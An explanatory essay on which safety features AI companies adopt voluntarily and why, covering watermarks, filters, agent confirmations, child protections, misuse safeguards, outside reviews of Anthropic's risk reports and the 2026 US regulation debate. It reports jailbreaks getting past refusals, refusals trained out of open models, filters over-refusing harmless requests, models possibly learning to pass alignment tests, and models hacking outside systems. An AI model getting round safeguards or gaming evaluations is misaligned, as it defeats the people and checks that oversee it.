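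Some users fear that the rules make AI writing worse. According to Uuk, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the drafters set the threshold for marking at 200 tokens. Outside tests of SynthID-Text support her claim for longer prose, but the detector they used missed most watermarked passages at 200 tokens.

Others complain that a rule against deception now stigmatises ordinary writing, as the title of Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) suggests. California avoided this dispute by leaving text out of its law, so the law does nothing about fake reviews or machine-written news.

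The most serious objection is that companies can comply in form only. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency": a maker can fully obey the marking rule while a person who receives the picture in a group chat never learns that AI made it. Article 50 does require that people get the information by the time they are first exposed to the content. But the European Commission interprets "first exposure" to a marked file as the moment someone opens a detector to check it, so people who never check receive no notice.

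The best argument for hidden marks is that they let platforms label files automatically, which is more practical than relying on every user to run a detector. China requires platforms to do this labelling, and California will from 2027. It is still optional in the EU, and Indicator's audits found that platforms label unevenly when they aren't required to.

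## Which safety features AI companies add unasked

OpenAI and Anthropic began to watermark text only when the EU required it, but they and most of their rivals had already built other safety features that no law required. The features differ in who pays for them and who benefits. The six factors from the simple model of adoption explain much of why companies added some early and others late.

| Feature | Who pays | Who mainly benefits | Main push |
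|---|---|---|---|
| Content filters | The AI company, and users whose harmless requests it refuses | Users, business customers and the company's own reputation | Buyers and bad publicity |
| Confirmation before an agent acts | The user, at every request | The user and the seller | Blame for costly mistakes |
| Parental controls, age checks and self-harm responses | The company, parents, and adults who have to prove their age | Minors, people in crisis and their families | Lawsuits, then laws |
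| Safeguards against biological and cyber misuse | The company, and researchers with legitimate requests | Strangers | Companies' own policies and the threat of regulation |
| Risk assessment before release | The company | Strangers | Companies' own policies, then laws in the EU and California |

### Filters and confirmations

A content filter checks what a user asks for, or what the model produces, and blocks material such as sexual images or instructions for violence. Every large AI company's chatbot has one. Businesses want filters because an obscene reply from the chatbot on their website can end up in a newspaper, so they notice a missing filter much sooner than car buyers notice a missing airbag. Microsoft turns filters on by default for the models it rents to businesses, and customers need its approval to turn them off entirely.

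Companies have less reason to filter material that hurts people who don't use or buy their product. Around the end of 2025, people began using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real women to make them appear nearly undressed. xAI first limited the image tool to paying subscribers. It announced a block on such edits in mid-January 2026, after regulators in several countries opened investigations and Indonesia and Malaysia cut off access to Grok.

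Confirmation requests protect users of AI agents, which are programs that use a model to act for someone, for example by booking a flight or changing files. Operator, a web-browsing agent OpenAI released in January 2025, asked for approval before placing an order or sending an email. Agents from the other large companies do much the same. A wrong purchase immediately costs the user money, and the user will blame the company, so confirmation requests benefit both.

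But each confirmation takes effort, and people buy agents to save effort. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been harmless, or people may have stopped reading them. Users can also turn the requests off, so confirmations, like seatbelts, may be installed but not used. In October 2025, Anthropic had already automated part of the protection with a sandbox, which limits the files and websites the agent can reach. It reported that the sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own work.

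### Protection for minors and people in crisis

Teenagers seldom ask for limits on a chatbot, parents may not know that their children use one, and a company that adds limits may see less usage. Under the simple model, such features should spread slowly without pressure, and the largest changes came after lawsuits.

| Date | Lawsuits and inquiries | Company changes | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over her 14-year-old son's suicide | Character.AI adds a pop-up with a crisis line | |
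| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | |
| August and September 2025 | Matthew and Maria Raine sue OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam; the Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies | OpenAI launches parental controls | |
| October 2025 | | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s | California enacts SB 243, on companion chatbots |
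| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle with several families | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages | SB 243 takes effect |
| September 2026 | | | California enacts SB 1119, which strengthens SB 243 |

OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued, and launched them within five weeks. California's SB 243, introduced in January 2025, may also have mattered, but it had been public for seven months without prompting such controls, which suggests that the lawsuit had more effect. Publicity also worked quickly. In August 2025 Reuters asked Meta about a passage in its internal rules that let its chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children, and Meta removed it.

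The Raines allege in their complaint that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. If the family is right about the flags, OpenAI could already detect the danger but lacked an adequate response.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The company therefore faces these crises constantly even though few of its users have them, just as any large online service does with hijacked accounts.

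Parental controls require a parent to act. At OpenAI, the parent has to link the teenager's account to their own, and the teenager can unlink it, but OpenAI then notifies the parent. Older products suggest that many families won't use these controls. Fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on at the end of 2022, according to the Washington Post. Age estimation doesn't depend on parents. OpenAI's software guesses from a person's behaviour whether they are under 18, and applies the teenage settings when it is unsure. Adults it misjudges can prove their age with a selfie, giving up some privacy so that children are protected.

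SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots, which hold ongoing, relationship-like conversations, to have a procedure for responding when users talk about suicide. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. OpenAI and Character.AI had already announced similar features, so the law probably mainly affected operators that had not been sued.

By the time Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as "Adam's Law", on 10 September 2026, about a dozen states had laws on companion chatbots. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes SB 1119 as the only one of these laws that makes operators assess the risks to children and submit to independent child-safety audits. It also requires age verification and default limits on how long a child can chat.

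Under SB 1119, a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. The law firm WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that the session's other AI and privacy bills leave enforcement to state officials. Lawsuits helped bring about the chatbot laws, and SB 1119 gives families firmer grounds for suing.

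### Safeguards that protect strangers

Someone who uses a chatbot to make a pathogen or break into a hospital's computers harms people who never bought the product. Yet several companies built safeguards against this before any American law required them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough for its own policy to require them. OpenAI added similar protections to its ChatGPT agent that July.

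Anthropic tested an early version of its filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The filters cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but they increased computing by 23.7% and led to slightly more refusals of harmless requests. A later version increased computing by only about 1%.

According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, companies add safety features voluntarily to compete for staff. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible companies attract the best staff and rivals copy them to compete. When a recruit says that a particular safety practice decided their choice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible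 because skilled AI researchers are scarce and can choose their employer. But the account flatters Anthropic, and Amodei concedes that the strategy works less well for a company that isn't in the lead.

Some AI companies have added weaker safeguards than others. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. Anyone can also download DeepSeek's models and train the remaining refusals out of them.

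One company's safeguard achieves less when a rival has none. Suppose nine of ten equally capable chatbots refuse to help with a weapon. Someone who tries two at random has a 20% chance of finding the one that will help, and trying all ten guarantees it. Real models differ in ability, so a safeguard on the strongest model still matters when only weaker models lack one.

Customers don't complain when a misuse filter stops working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its chemical and biological classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. Users posting screenshots would probably have exposed a gap in the filter against obscene replies within days.

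Safeguards against hacking burden honest customers more, because a request to find a flaw in a network may come from an attacker or from the network's owner. In February 2026 OpenAI began offering its strongest cybersecurity abilities to people who verify their identity, which makes defenders' work easier but keeps the restrictions for everyone else.

Risk assessment before release has even less commercial appeal, since a company gains little by publishing bad news about its own product. Anthropic nevertheless published an assessment in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) explains that it was practice for obligations the company might later have under its own policy. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one in August.

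Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and assess models before release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. An assessment may not change a company's decision. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

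### Promises that depend on rivals

Some safety policies let a company relax its safeguards if competitors do without them. A footnote in Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's products would then add little to the danger. But Anthropic would publicly disclose the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, promising to confirm first that the danger had really changed, to announce any adjustment, and to stay more protective than the rival.

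In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. It dropped a promise to hold back models above certain capability levels until adequate safeguards were ready, and it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

Such clauses make some sense, because a company that withholds a dangerous model when a similar one is freely available loses customers and protects few people. But the company has to judge whether its rival's model is equally capable and equally unguarded, and it profits from concluding that both are true. If every company has such a clause, one careless release can free the others from their promises, one after another.

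The EU has begun to limit these clauses. Uuk reports that in July 2026 the European Commission's AI Office told companies that had signed its code of practice for general-purpose models that they could invoke such a clause only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate evidence and procedural safeguards. American companies face no comparable rule at home.

### How far companies kept their pledges

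Besides watermarking, the promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limits. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 signatories had done what it promised.

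The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only that July, scored lowest, at 13%. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with an average of 17%. Across three questions, the 16 companies together earned about eight of 48 possible points, and eleven companies earned none. Yet companies have a commercial reason to guard their weights, because a thief who copied them would have the model. Secrecy probably explains much of the low score. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and acknowledge that some may have kept quiet about their defences for security reasons. They also note that some signatories largely don't develop models.

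The scores therefore measure disclosure better than conduct. They also can't be used to tell whether the pledge changed anything, because the companies might have done the same without it. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then released. In September, the White House changed this for new signatories to models more powerful than the company's own best. The carmakers' braking pledge had a numerical target and annual results for each company, but the White House set up no way to check on the AI companies.

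Outside reviewers have examined Anthropic's conduct much more closely. In February 2026, the company claimed that the risk from models automating research was very low. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

In October three METR researchers assessed another claim, from Anthropic's August report, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its maker did not intend) was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would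 detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or cut parts of it. It cut nothing, although the review was unflattering. METR saw far more for a later study but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. That may well be true, but the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of checking it.

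METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. These reviews show that a voluntary arrangement can produce serious outside criticism. The arrangement is still limited, because Anthropic decides which evidence the public sees and no law obliges it to act on METR's conclusions.

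### The 2026 argument over binding rules

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". Companies are to set up "four layers of controls and auditing", including reviews by outside evaluators and supervision by independent board members. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. Basu notes that the accord mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Amodei signed but called it "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the matter as settled.

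In November Amodei proposed a law for the companies that build the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic has begun some of these steps on its own, but a company that waits 90 days while its rivals do not is at a disadvantage. A law would apply the same delay to all of them, as EU payment rules did with identity checks at online shops.

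Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. He had already suggested in September that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which set off the latest calls for reform, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). He also says that fear of AI is "becoming a panic" and that developers are responsible for safety (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He argues that companies need nobody's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026).

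OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training that autumn to improve safety, which supports Sacks on that point. It is unclear whether they could keep doing so while rivals pressed ahead, and the clauses tied to rivals' conduct suggest that they doubt it themselves.

Some people who want regulation also support the capture charge. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026), published in the left-leaning New Republic, argues that Trump is wrong to reject rules but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by a blogger who takes AI risk very seriously, discusses a federal bill that Anthropic drafted and that leaked in the autumn. It judges the bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing", given how much state law it would have overridden. Carmakers behaved similarly in the 1980s, when they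 campaigned for seatbelt laws to escape a rule on airbags. Capture is a reason to read a company's draft closely, but it doesn't show that a binding rule is unnecessary.

The US government already has more control over releases than its official position suggests. In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order for a "voluntary framework" that gives officials access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

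The framework creates no legal duty to submit a model, so it is not strictly a mandate, but a company that has watched a rival lose its best products for 19 days has little reason to refuse. Companies also can't easily tell what officials want, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that executives who had backed Trump's deregulation called this ad hoc crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

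Another objection to binding rules is that the technology changes too fast for them. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, does not oppose oversight, but argues that people are discussing audits before the science can support them. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. If so, an auditor would have no known way to verify the companies' claims.

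Anthropic's own record supports this worry. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, both revised since the previous report in February, six months earlier. A law that had fixed the February thresholds would already be out of date. Airbag regulation had the same problem, since a federal test designed to protect unbelted men led to bags that killed children.

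But legislatures are slow, as Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. If lawmakers wait until the science settles, companies' own policies will govern the most dangerous years. A law can avoid some of the difficulty by requiring companies to publish evidence rather than meet a fixed threshold. SB 53 does roughly this, and it is close to what Cotra wants. California has also followed Connecticut and Virginia in creating a state-recognised system of independent AI audits, though the auditors will lack settled methods, a problem Cotra describes.

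Congress has passed no comparable law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that their leaders want an AI bill and could pass one, although the White House may resist.
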